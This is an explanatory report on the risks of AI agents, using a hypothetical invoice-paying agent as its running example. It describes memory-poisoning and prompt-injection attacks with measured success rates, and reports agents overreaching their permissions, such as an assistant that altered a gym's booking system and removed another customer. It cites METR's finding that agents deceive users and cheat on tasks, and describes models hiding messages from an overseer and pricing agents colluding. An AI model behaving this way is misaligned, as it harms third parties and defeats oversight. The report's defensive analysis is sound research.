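Over a long run, an agent can also move gradually away from its original goal (goal drift). Suppose the company tells the paying agent to write off differences of less than €50 and refer larger ones to a clerk. Schneider notes that some harnesses shorten earlier reasoning and tool results to save space. If the harness shortens the instructions too, the prompt may contain only "clear the differences" by step 80, and an agent following it may write off a €400 difference that the company wanted referred to a clerk.

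Drift might also happen while the full instructions remain in the prompt, if the agent gives more weight to its recent work. Sinha and colleagues' experiments do not test this, because the model received exact instructions for what to do next at every turn. The company could test this by stopping the agent at step 80 and giving the same decision to a new copy with only the original instructions and the relevant records. If the two often disagree, the earlier steps have changed how the agent decides.

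### Shortcuts and overreach

Specification gaming means achieving a goal as stated in a way its author did not want. For example, a manager might tell the paying agent to make sure no invoice is overdue by Friday. The agent could meet this goal by changing the due dates in the ledger instead of paying the invoices.

An AI assistant in Australia harmed another customer while booking gym classes for its user. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), summarising an ABC News report of August 10, 2026, says the assistant made changes in the booking system so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed the other customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The assistant's method served the user's request, but the user had not explicitly approved it.

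The directorate treats the case as an example of the misalignment risks in its May guidance. It advises people to review and approve what their agents do, particularly when other people or outside services are involved. It also warns online services that agents may find and exploit their weaknesses quickly and at scale. This warning matters because the gym had no control over the assistant and could protect its customers only by making its booking system refuse such changes. A single news report shows that this kind of harm can happen, but not how common it is.

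More extensive evidence comes from METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June and summarises a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR rated incidents on two scales. Overreach is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources it was not supposed to have. Deceptiveness covers the steps it took to hide its actions, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence. METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power.

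The incidents came from published reports, private reports by the companies and cheating in METR's own tests. These are only the known cases, so we cannot calculate a rate per task from them. METR also set unusually hard tasks, and an agent that processes ordinary invoices may have less reason to cheat. Longer jobs may still increase the risk, because they contain more obstacles that an agent could get around improperly.

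Cheating can also distort measures of reliability, because a run that cheats successfully looks like a success. METR uses automated searches and human reviewers to find such runs before it calculates a time horizon. A company that judges its agent only by whether invoices are still overdue would count changing the due dates as a success.

Greater ability does not necessarily reduce specification gaming. A more capable agent makes fewer mistakes and may better understand what people want, but it can also find more loopholes. The company can close some of these loopholes in the harness, for example by letting the paying agent read due dates but not change them. But the company has to anticipate each one, and Schneider notes that specifying an agent for every eventuality is harder than writing a prompt for a narrow task.

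### A gap in the three-part account

Accumulated errors, conflicting tasks, goal drift and specification gaming can all occur with a single agent, so they are not multi-agent risks. They are also not simply inherited from predictive or generative AI. An agent may inherit the tendency to misread a number, but its errors can also affect later steps. If a fraud model misreads one invoice, it still scores the next one independently, whereas an agent that pays invoices carries the wrong balance forward.

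The inheritance test is less conclusive for the gym case. If a tester showed the model everything the assistant had seen and done, the model might well propose removing the other customer, which would make the failure inherited. But the assistant reached that point through its own earlier actions, and the proposal could affect the other customer only because the assistant had access to the booking system. At least part of the risk therefore comes from letting a single agent act over time.

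Developers recognise several of these problems. *The Perils of Agency* reports interviews of about an hour each with 35 IBM developers, all from different product teams. Nineteen said that agents make model inaccuracy a bigger problem because errors compound over many turns. Eight worried that agents would break the rules in their instructions, and one of them said that "the constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints". Another developer's agent came to the attention of the company's security team because it had tried to find and delete the root folder, which contains every file on a computer.

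Interviews like these can show what developers worry about and why, but not how often their agents fail. All the participants worked at one company and had already dealt with the risks of agents. The researchers also prompted them with lists of principles and risks, which may have influenced what they mentioned.

The researchers compared the concerns developers raised in interviews with the AI Risk Atlas, which combines several earlier lists of AI risks. The atlas did not fully cover three of the ten agent risks they identified: breaking the agent's rules, compounding errors and compounding delays, each of which a single agent can cause.

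## Memory and permissions that change while an agent runs

An agent's threat surface can grow after release even if nobody changes the model. Suppose the company tests its paying agent in January with an empty memory, four tools and a short list of approved actions. By June the agent has written hundreds of notes, employees have clicked "always allow" dozens of times, and the company has connected three more tools.

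### How an agent remembers

A language model retains nothing between sessions by itself, so the harness stores notes for it. At the start of a session, the harness searches for notes relevant to the new task and adds any it finds to the prompt. At the end, the model or a separate program selects what to keep.

Kim and colleagues point out that agents usually search their memory by meaning, while traditional software looks up records through fixed queries. An agent can therefore retrieve a note about a supplier's bank details during any task that resembles it, no matter who wrote the text the note was based on.

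Suppose an attacker sends an invoice in January with hidden text stating that the supplier may change its bank account by email. The agent saves this statement as a company rule. In April the attacker emails a new account number, and the agent retrieves the rule, updates the supplier's record and pays the new account. The April email contains no hidden instruction. An investigator who reads the April log will see the agent following what looks like company policy, and may no longer have the January log.

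An honest mistake could have the same effect. If a clerk lets the agent skip one approval for an urgent invoice, the agent might record it as a standing exception.

### Experiments on memory poisoning

Kim and colleagues class memory poisoning among the attacks that require access to an agent's internals, the strongest assumption about attacker access in their survey. Two experiments from 2026 assumed an attacker with much less access.

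In *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), the attacker could add text to one tool result in an agent's first session, but could not change the user's requests, the memory software or any later result. In the paper's example, an email misstates a user's preference so that the agent forwards every future invoice to the attacker. The researchers joined AgentDojo tasks into 93 runs of 3 to 35 sessions. Each session began with a fresh prompt, so only memory could carry the attack forward. The agent used GPT-5.6 Luna and one of five memory systems.

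With plain malicious text, the attack worked in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. The researchers then had another model tune the text for each system:

| Memory system | Attack worked in the first session | Attack worked in at least one later session | Share of all later sessions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 19% | 71% | 44% |
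| Memora (linked facts and past sessions) | 25% | 67% | 30% |
| Letta (layers of memory) | 26% | 51% | 46% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 10% | 40% | 21% |
| Graphiti (a graph of related facts) | 4% | 30% | 9% |

A test that stopped after the first session would have missed most of this. Longer runs give the attack more chances, but it also affected a larger share of later sessions than of first sessions in all five systems. That pattern depends on the tuning, which targeted later sessions. Without tuning, the text worked more often immediately than later.

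An agent that obeyed a poisoned note could also save a record of having done so, which then became a second poisoned note that would remain even if the original were deleted. With the tuned text and A-MEM, 63% of the sessions that retrieved any poisoned note retrieved at least one of these later ones.

Existing memories weakened the attack. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations and mixed tasks from different workplaces, the attack worked in 0% to 45% of runs and in at most 5.3% of later sessions. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) also found that correct, relevant memories made an agent harder to poison. Tests that start with an empty memory may overstate the risk of any one malicious document to an agent that has worked for months, although that agent has also read many more documents.

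The other experiment separated the attack into stages. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, gave the attacker control of one document that a user asks an assistant to read. The attacker could not see the memory or the model, and took no part in the later conversation. For the attack to succeed, the assistant has to store the false memory, retrieve it later and act on it:

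$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{stored})\,P(\text{retrieved}\mid\text{stored})\,P(\text{acted on}\mid\text{retrieved}).$$

When a separate program managed the memory and the later task was related to the false memory, the rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 5.5%, 94% and 60%, which multiply to about 3%. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, they were 82.5%, 95% and 80%, which multiply to about 63%. Across six models, the measured success rate was 3% to 66% for related agent tasks and at most 5% for unrelated ones.

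The models therefore differed most in what they saved to memory. Even Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant model, acted on a false memory in 60% of related tasks after retrieving one.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared two agents, Hermes and OpenClaw, and found Hermes more vulnerable to every class of attack. Hermes copies its saved memory into the model's main instructions at the start of each session, which helps with long jobs but gives a poisoned note the same place in the prompt as a genuine one.

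### Permissions that accumulate

Scope creep means that an agent's access grows beyond what its job requires. One cause is the "always allow" button. When an employee clicks it to approve an action for one task, the harness saves a rule that also applies to later tasks.

*When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how eight coding agents store approvals and measured how quickly approvals accumulate in four of them. Goose saved only the name of the tool, and after one ordinary task, every test action that had previously needed approval ran without it. Gemini CLI saved the main command, and the share of such actions that ran without approval rose from 12% after one task to 84% after 64. Codex and OpenCode matched more of each command, and their shares reached only 12% and 11%.

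The researchers then ran 508 prompt-injection cases with and without saved approvals, using rules modelled on these products. For an attack to succeed, the model must attempt the harmful action, the harness must allow it without an approval prompt, and the action must have the intended effect. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite after 64 tasks, the probabilities of these steps were 0.476, 0.995 and 0.741, which multiply to a success rate of 35.1%. With no saved approvals, the harness always showed an approval prompt, so the success rate was zero.

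The model attempted the harmful action less often after 64 tasks than at the start, but by then the harness had almost stopped prompting for approval. Claude Sonnet 5 almost never attempted the action, so saved approvals made no difference to its results.

The 35.1% figure is probably an upper limit on the effect, because the study counts every attack that triggers an approval request as stopped, and some employees would click "allow" anyway.

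### Approvals that go out of date

An approval can also become wrong because something else changes. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security flaws that the makers of Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code had already fixed. In 12 of them, the agent could do something the approval had never covered, such as run a command with arguments hidden from the user. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a later change. For example, if a Cursor user approved a connection to an outside tool, the approval still held after someone edited the command behind that connection. These cases show that the problem occurs in real products, but not how often attackers exploited it.

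Santos-Grueiro also tested what agents do when someone withdraws an approval mid-task or changes a fact it depended on. The instructions allowed agents to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Without notice, GPT-5.6 Sol made the unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With timely notice, the numbers fell to one and zero. In many of the runs without notice, the agent had no way to discover that the approval or its conditions no longer held. But GPT-5.6 Sol still made the change in eight of the 14 runs where its tools could have revealed this.

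An agent that follows its instructions can therefore still act on an expired approval. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information over time, found that only 72 dealt with authority. It found ways to grant and check permissions, but almost no ways to withdraw them while an agent runs or to let them expire.

### Updates that are safe only separately

The company might test each new tool or instruction before adding it and still create a dangerous combination. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. An agent has a rule that members of an authorised group may use any bank account it knows about, but it does not yet know of any. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds an account to the agent's memory. Either update alone would be harmless, but together they give Bob access to the account.

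To find such cases, the researchers took pairs of updates to the memory, instructions, skills and tools of an agent running on Qwen3-32B, with no attacker involved. They ran each task with neither update, with each one alone and with both. A pair qualified only if the agent was safe without the updates, and both safe and useful with either one alone.

| Test | Qualifying pairs | Unsafe together |
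|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 157 | 22 (14.0%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) |

They also found 18 sets of three updates that were unsafe together, even though each update and each pair was safe on its own. The rates depend heavily on how the researchers chose the combinations, so these rates are not estimates of how often a company would encounter the problem.

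Testing every combination of an agent's components quickly becomes impractical. An agent with 10 versions each of its memory, instructions and tools has $3\times10^2+10^3=1{,}300$ possible combinations of two or three kinds of component. One new version of the tools adds 120 more.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into using its own permissions on their behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the term with a nearly true story about a compiler, a program that translates code.

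The compiler had permission to write to its own folder, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

Hardy could find no error in the code that wrote the debugging output. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it and "became wrong" when the company later gave the compiler permission to write to the folder. The compiler had one authority from the company and another from the user, and it could not specify which one it was using.

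Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants access to it. The user would give the compiler a token for the output file, and the compiler would use it only to write the output. A user with no token for the billing file could not direct output there.

The paying agent is in a similar position. It reads a supplier's email but pays with the company's authority.

### The procurement scenario

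The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies combine several of these problems in their example of a procurement agent:

1. An organisation wants purchases to go through quickly, so it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts.
2. It reviews these permissions once, when it deploys the agent.
3. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's decisions without checking them.
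4. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses.
5. The attacker sends carefully worded requests, and the agent changes contracts and approves payments that the attacker could not have approved directly.
6. The logs show a trusted agent at work, which delays detection.

The danger was what the agent might do after reading the tool's output. The organisation considered the tool low-risk, presumably because it based its assessment on what the tool could do by itself.

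The agencies call this a confused deputy, but they also write that the attacker inherits the agent's privileges, which could describe password theft. A short expiry time helps against theft because a copied password stops working once it expires, but it does little against a confused deputy, which uses its own valid password. Narrower permissions would limit the damage in both cases.

Most of the scenario does not require AI. An organisation could give a simple payment script too much access, never review that access, and connect the script to a tool that an attacker later compromises. Only the carefully worded requests depend on a language model.

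### The argument that none of this is new

Some security specialists conclude that agents create no new kind of risk. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, takes this view and attributes the danger to the access that agents inherit. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Agents are software with permissions.
- Security engineering already knows how to handle software with permissions.
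- Agents therefore make existing risks larger but add no new kind.

Much of the evidence suggests that these problems predate language-model agents. Hardy described the confused deputy decades earlier. Software makers already used the term "time-of-check to time-of-use" errors for approvals that remain in force after their conditions change, and the vendors in Santos-Grueiro's study used that category for four of the five flaws in which something had changed. Engineers also knew that software features can work separately and fail together. Scale can still make these problems serious, since an agent can misuse a permission hundreds of times before anyone notices.

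The six agencies partly agree. They describe AI systems as "fundamentally IT systems" and advise organisations to manage their security within existing cyber security frameworks, but they also conclude that the risks of agents extend beyond those of traditional software and generative AI. These positions are compatible because an existing framework can accommodate a new kind of risk.

The main objection is to the premise that security engineering already handles such software. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that developers can fix a classical confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable". The model processes instructions and data in the same way, so a complete fix may never exist.

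The programmers of Hardy's compiler knew which line of code wrote the debugging output, so they could attach the user's authority to that line. The paying agent has no such line, because its model composes each payment request at run time from company instructions, old notes and a stranger's email. Nobody can say in advance which of these will determine the result.

A defender of the argument could reply that engineers often use components they do not trust by limiting what those components can do. David C recommends a similar approach, in which ordinary software constrains the agent's actions and the agent's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. While reading a supplier's email, the paying agent could then submit an invoice or ask about a payment, as the supplier could, but it could not change the account on file.

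The company would have to give up some of the agent's flexibility, as it would with a fixed sequence of steps. David C accepts that the remaining risk is too high for some systems, which may be poor uses for a language model.

The argument therefore holds for scope creep and stale approvals, which come from flaws in ordinary software that engineers can fix. It is weaker for a deputy that decides what to do by interpreting untrusted language. The permissions are familiar, but engineers have no reliable way to make that decision safe and may not find one.

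### Defences for each mechanism

| Problem | Defence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Access grows beyond the job | Least privilege: only the access that the current task needs | Unusual but legitimate tasks need a person |
| An approval outlives its conditions, or updates combine badly | A check at each action | The check covers only the facts and combinations that someone has identified |
| Old permissions accumulate, or a thief copies a password | Credentials that expire with the task | More requests for approval |
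| A false note stays in memory | A record of where each note came from | A trusted source can also be wrong |
| Someone discovers the harm late | Reversible actions and saved earlier versions | Nobody can recall leaked data |

Least privilege works better when approvals are narrow. In the tests with 64 earlier tasks, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that approvals for a whole tool led to attack success rates of 11% to 35% on the four most affected models. Approvals for one exact resource cut the rates to between 1% and 4%. Approvals that expired with the task cut them to zero, but the agent had to ask for approval again in every later task.

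If the harness checks an approval before sending a payment, someone can still withdraw the approval between the two steps. To prevent this, Santos-Grueiro has the service that carries out the action check the approval in the same indivisible step, which added less than a millisecond on average. Checking for dangerous combinations of updates takes longer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues built a monitor that looked only at combinations active in the current task. It reduced the AgentDojo failures from 22 to 2 and added about 33 seconds per task, compared with 104 seconds for checking every action.

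For memory, the company could have the harness label each note with its source and refuse to treat a supplier's text as company policy. Any note the agent derives from a labeled one would need the same label. Neither memory experiment tested a harness that enforces such labels. Pulipaka and colleagues tried a weaker version, in which the prompt marked outside text and told the model not to form memories from it. The share of action-related attacks that GPT-5.5 stored fell from 91.5% to 2.0%, but for DeepSeek V4-Pro it fell only from 88.5% to 40.5%.

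These labels would also make the damage easier to reverse. If the company discovers in April that a poisoned note entered memory in January, restoring the January version would erase three months of legitimate notes. With a record of sources, it could delete only the notes that came from the malicious invoice and review the payments that relied on them. It could recover money only from payments that had not yet cleared, which is a reason to delay the first payment to any new account.

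## What makes a risk multi-agent

Poisoned memories, stale approvals and goal drift can all affect an agent that never interacts with another agent. Once the suppliers have agents too, a payment can also go wrong because of how the agents affect each other. The company needs to distinguish between the two kinds of failure because retraining its own agent may not fix a fault in the interaction.

### A working test

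*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) defines multi-agent risks as hazards that arise specifically from interactions between agents, including some that are "entirely absent when agents operate individually". *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) excludes any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system.

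Such definitions are hard to apply without a comparison. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) count a risk as emergent only if it cannot be observed in tests of a single model. Yet their list of risks includes sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever is speaking, which a tester can observe in one chatbot.

A more practical test is to imagine one agent with all the information, tools and permissions of the group, and ask whether the same failure remains. Suppose one of the company's agents receives a notice that a delivery is late but does not pass it on to the paying agent, which then pays for goods that have not arrived. A single agent with both jobs would have had the notice, so the failure is multi-agent. If the paying agent misreads €1,240 as €12,400, a single agent would probably make the same mistake, so that failure is probably not multi-agent.

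Whether a risk is multi-agent can be a matter of degree. If one agent leaks data in 2% of runs and a group of agents leaks it in 10%, interaction has made an existing risk worse.

Researchers can run this comparison as an experiment, but few have. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and examines 44 that mainly evaluate such systems. In 21 of these, a single-agent comparison could have shown whether interaction made the failure worse, but only six included one. The other 15 show that attacks work on groups of agents, but not that they would work less well on one agent.

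### Three hard cases

The first difficulty is that copies of one model can make the same mistakes. Suppose the company has three copies of an agent vote on each invoice and pays if at least two approve. Each copy wrongly approves 10% of fake invoices. The group would approve only 2.8% of them if the copies' mistakes were independent, but 10%, the same as a single agent, if the copies always made the same mistakes.

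The wrong approvals are therefore inherited, but the company has also lost the protection it expected from the vote, a protection only a group can offer. Using different models may not fully restore it. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time.

Copies of an agent can also fail because there are several of them. Two copies might pick up the same unpaid invoice at the same moment and both pay it. A single agent handling both tasks would normally have a record of the first payment.

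An agent that hands work to sub-agents is harder to judge. In an invented example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot sends a booking agent a plain-text request that doesn't name a departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong city.

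Reid and colleagues treat this as a communication failure between agents. But the contractor never mentioned an airport, so a single agent might have made the same guess. If the chatbot could see the contractor's home city and didn't pass it on to the booking agent, though, a single agent would probably have avoided the mistake. The proposed remedy is to have the chatbot fill in a form and the booking agent stop if the airport is blank, which helps in both cases.

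A single agent that does all the work has a longer prompt, which can itself cause errors. A tester therefore has to check whether the single agent fails in the same way, not just whether it fails.

Agents with opposed interests create a different problem. Suppose the company's agent and a supplier's agent haggle over an early-payment discount until the deadline passes, although both firms would have gained from a deal. A single agent with all the information could find a deal immediately, so the failure is multi-agent. But that single agent would need a goal. If it works for the company, it will push the supplier to the lowest price the supplier would accept. If it works for both firms, someone must already have decided how to divide the gain between them.

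When a failure has no meaningful single-agent version, Yang, Xu and colleagues recommend keeping the agents and changing the relation between them. For example, researchers could let each agent verify the other's claims and count how many more deals they reach. Of the 36 evaluations where this approach applied, 12 used it.

### Why two safe agents can be unsafe together

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents can each be safe and still be unsafe together. The proof treats an agent as a set of capabilities, meaning things it can do or obtain. Rules state which capabilities together produce another. The closure $\mathrm{cl}(A)$ is everything an agent can reach by starting with the set $A$ and applying the rules repeatedly. If $F$ is the set of forbidden capabilities, $A$ is safe when

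$$\mathrm{cl}(A)\cap F=\varnothing.$$

The proof needs only three capabilities and one rule. In the invoice example, they could be:

- $u_1$: change the bank account on file for a supplier.
- $u_2$: pay the account on file.
- $f$: send money to any account, which the company forbids.
- The rule: $u_1$ and $u_2$ together produce $f$.

An agent with only $u_1$ or only $u_2$ cannot reach $f$, but the two agents together can, because $\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1,u_2\})=\{u_1,u_2,f\}$. This result depends on the rule requiring both capabilities. If every rule required only one capability, one of the agents could already reach anything the pair could reach, so two safe agents would always be safe together.

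Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied combinations of privileges for decades. Accountants separate duties for the same reason, so the clerk who edits supplier records does not make the payments.

The theorem shows that dangerous combinations are possible, so a company that tests each agent and then connects them has no guarantee that the group is safe, however good the individual tests were. It does not show how often such combinations occur. Spera also analysed 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% included a step that needed several earlier results together. Such a step can be ordinary, like needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight, so the figure is not a rate of incidents, or even of dangerous combinations.

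The example also fails the working test, because a single agent with both $u_1$ and $u_2$ can still reach $f$. The same is true of every danger in this framework, because Spera represents a group by pooling its members' capabilities, and the single agent in the test would have the same pool. Two harmless updates to one agent can combine in the same way, as when one update authorised Bob and another added a bank account.

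A dangerous combination is easier to miss when there are several agents, because different teams or firms may each check only their own. Spera proposes listing the smallest dangerous combinations once and comparing every new group of agents with the list. The list could be very long. If a forbidden result requires ten things and each can be obtained in two ways, there are 1,024 combinations. Two firms would also have to tell each other what their agents can do.

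### Miscoordination

Hammond and colleagues divide multi-agent failures into three modes. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to act together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would be better for some of them and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate when they are supposed to compete.

To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-3.5 to drive. One learned a US rule to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, and the other an Indian rule to pull over to the left. Another model described each road scene in words, and the two drivers chose their actions. The drivers failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

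Each driver had learned a workable rule, and a single agent controlling both cars could pick one side, so this failure passes the working test. But the researchers built the mismatch into the experiment, so the failure rate does not measure how often real agents have incompatible habits. Two drivers trained on the same rule would be a better comparison than untrained models, because training may have changed more than the side they chose.

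Reid and colleagues cite a study of multi-agent software by Cemri and colleagues, in which about a third of failures were miscoordination between agents. The agents withheld information, failed to ask for clarification, strayed from the task or acted against their own stated reasoning. Bisconti and colleagues note that the study's other categories cover faults in system design and verification.

Under the working test, one in three is probably too high an estimate of the multi-agent share, because a single agent can also wander off a task or fail to ask its user a question. Withholding information from another agent, however, requires more than one agent.

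Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as agents get better at communicating, except when agents must act in a split second or cannot exchange messages. But they think more capable agents may make conflict and collusion worse.

### Conflict

A shared resource can put agents in conflict even if none of them wants to harm the others. Suppose five agents fish in a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish. The fish they leave each month double, up to 100 tonnes. If each agent takes 10 tonnes, 50 remain and the lake refills.

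If one agent takes 20 tonnes, only 40 remain, and the stock grows back to 80. From then on, each agent can take only 8 tonnes a month without shrinking the stock further. The greedy agent gained 10 tonnes once and loses 2 a month, so its losses take five months to cancel the gain. The group loses 10 tonnes every month. A single agent with the whole lake would bear all of that loss and would have much less reason to overfish.

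Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models on problems like this in GovSim, simulations of fishing, grazing and pollution. Hammond and colleagues report that even with the most advanced models, the resource survived in only 54% of cases. According to Reid and colleagues, the agents had neutral instructions and could have chosen a sustainable strategy.

Some of those collapses may have come from poor planning rather than competition. To find out, researchers could give one agent the whole lake and measure how often the fish still run out. The models in the study are also old, and newer ones may plan better.

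Better planning would not remove the incentive to overfish, and an agent that overfishes may be serving its owner faithfully. Hammond and colleagues therefore argue that aligning each agent with its owner is not enough to prevent conflict when the owners' interests differ. They also describe a war game by Rivera and colleagues in which agents controlled eight nations. All five language models tested escalated in some form, even from neutral starting conditions.

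Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint does not protect a shared resource, because less restrained agents will take whatever the others leave. People have sustained shared resources with monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase with repeated violations. Agents would need similar rules and someone with the power to enforce them.

### Collusion

Two sellers can keep prices high without exchanging a message. Suppose two petrol stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents per litre, earning €100 a day. One cuts its price by 2 cents and attracts another 500 litres a day, so it earns €120. When the other station matches the cut, both return to selling 1,000 litres, and each earns €80.

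The price cut gains €20 before it starts to lose money if the rival takes a day to respond, but less than €1 if the rival's software responds within an hour. A pricing algorithm can learn from experience that price cuts are unprofitable, even if nobody designed it to collude.

Reid and colleagues report that pricing agents built on language models have colluded in simulations, but Hammond and colleagues say there is little research on collusion by such agents. The best evidence from real markets concerns simpler software. Many German petrol stations began using pricing algorithms in 2017, and Assad and colleagues studied how their margins changed. Hammond and colleagues report that margins rose 28% in markets with two competitors. Reid and colleagues give a figure of about 36% for markets with two or three, perhaps from a different version of the study.

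Language models may also be able to collude through hidden messages. In an experiment by Motwani and colleagues, one model had to hide a message in innocent-looking text so that another model could decode it but an equally capable overseer would not notice it. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while the older GPT-2 showed no ability. The researchers told the models to hide the messages, so the experiment did not test whether they would do so without being told.

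The working test wrongly classifies collusion as a single-agent failure. If one agent set prices for both petrol stations, it would have no competitor and could charge even more, so the high prices would remain. The harm comes from two agents behaving like one when customers depend on them to compete.

A second comparison fixes this by keeping the agents separate and removing the link between them. For example, researchers could hide each station's prices from the other's algorithm and see whether margins fall. The table gives the expected results of both comparisons.

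| Failure | One agent with everything | Separate agents with no link |
|---|---|---|
| Copies misread the same invoice | Remains | Remains |
| Copies pay the same invoice twice | Disappears | Disappears |
| Drivers pull over to opposite sides | Disappears | Disappears |
| Agents overfish a shared lake | Mostly disappears | Mostly disappears |
| Agents combine permissions to pay a forbidden account | Remains | Disappears |
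| Rival pricing agents keep prices high | Remains | Disappears |

The misread invoice is the only failure here that neither change affects, so it is the only one that does not depend on interaction. Collusion and combined permissions depend on the link between agents, but a single agent could do the same harm. In both cases, somebody was relying on the agents to stay separate.

### Seven risk factors

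Hammond and colleagues also identify seven conditions that can lead to these failures. The conditions can overlap, and the list is not meant to be complete:

- Information asymmetries: a supplier's agent knows that the goods are faulty, and the company's agent does not.
- Network effects: a small change to one agent or connection alters the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures: firms keep the agents that win the best deals, which may be the ones that mislead.
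- Destabilising dynamics: agents react to each other's reactions, so a small price change can lead to large swings.
- Commitment and trust: two agents miss a good deal because neither can prove that it will keep its word.
- Emergent agency: a group acquires an ability or pursues a goal that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: attackers find new openings, such as using several models together to get around safeguards that work on each one.

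### Failures that predate language models

None of these failures requires a language model. Overfishing and price-fixing are much older than computers, and simple programs have caused several well-known multi-agent failures. Reid and colleagues note that algorithmic trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, which temporarily removed roughly $1 trillion from the value of US shares.

In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of a biology textbook to about $24 million by reacting to each other. If, for example, one seller always charges 1% less than its rival, and the rival always charges 25% more than the first seller, each round multiplies the price by $0.99\times1.25=1.2375$, so a $50 book passes $24 million after 62 rounds. Each rule might look reasonable to the seller using it, and a single program selling both copies would not compete with itself.

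The history shows that interaction creates risks a single agent does not have, and some of the best evidence comes from outside the laboratory. That history also suggests remedies, such as the automatic trading halts that stock exchanges use. A sceptic could conclude that "multi-agent risk" is a new name for an old problem.

Reid and colleagues argue that language-model agents still change the problem. Fast feedback between programs was mostly a concern in specialised areas such as high-frequency trading, but general-purpose agents could bring it to insurance, energy and ordinary shopping. A firm can run thousands of copies of an agent with the same flaw, and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit does not deter an agent as it might an employee.

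Competition authorities have long dealt with firms that agree to fix prices, but Hammond and colleagues point out that existing laws may not cover collusion between AI systems, and that it can be hard to attribute intent to an algorithm. The failures are mostly familiar, but there is a larger change in how widely and quickly they can happen and in who can stop them.

### Who can act

Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into three tiers, according to the minimum set of rules that binds all the agents.

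Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. It can require structured messages between agents, use different models for different jobs, test the whole system and shut it down. The company has this power over its own agents, but it could lose control of the wider system without noticing. If a supplier starts using an agent to answer email, the company's agents will be dealing with one it does not govern, even though the company has changed nothing.

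Under federated governance, several organisations agree on rules or join a platform that sets them, but each still controls its own agents. The organisations can use the shared agreement to define terms such as "deadline" and to settle disputes, and the platform can delay transactions and monitor all participants together.

A failure can have a single-agent cause and still need several parties to repair it. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent with a $20,000 limit. During a negotiation lasting several days, its owner lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The cause is one agent's outdated permission, and the same mistake could happen if the seller were human. But the buyer cannot cancel the deal alone and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

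Collusion especially needs action by the marketplace, because the sellers profit from it. Reid and colleagues suggest that marketplaces watch for prices that move together across sellers and require sellers to monitor their agents' messages and written reasoning. They warn against training agents to avoid whatever the monitors detect, because the agents may learn less visible ways to collude.

In open environments, agents meet on the internet and nobody can set rules for all of them. The company can limit its agent to narrow tasks, so that a hostile agent has little to exploit. If it wants to give its agent more freedom, it can adopt voluntary standards for identity and reputation and deal mainly with others that have adopted them. It should still assume that any unfamiliar agent may be hostile.

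The systems that would support those standards are largely immature. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. A supplier with 200 good reviews from other agents could therefore own all of those agents. Credentials linking each agent to a verified person or firm would expose this, but no widely trusted body issues them. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body could organise this with government funding, but report that none has done so.

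## How errors, attacks and cheating spread between agents

When agents act on each other's output, one agent's failure can cause others to fail, which is called a cascade. An agent can pass on a mistake, an attacker's instruction or a way of cheating.

### Errors that look like facts

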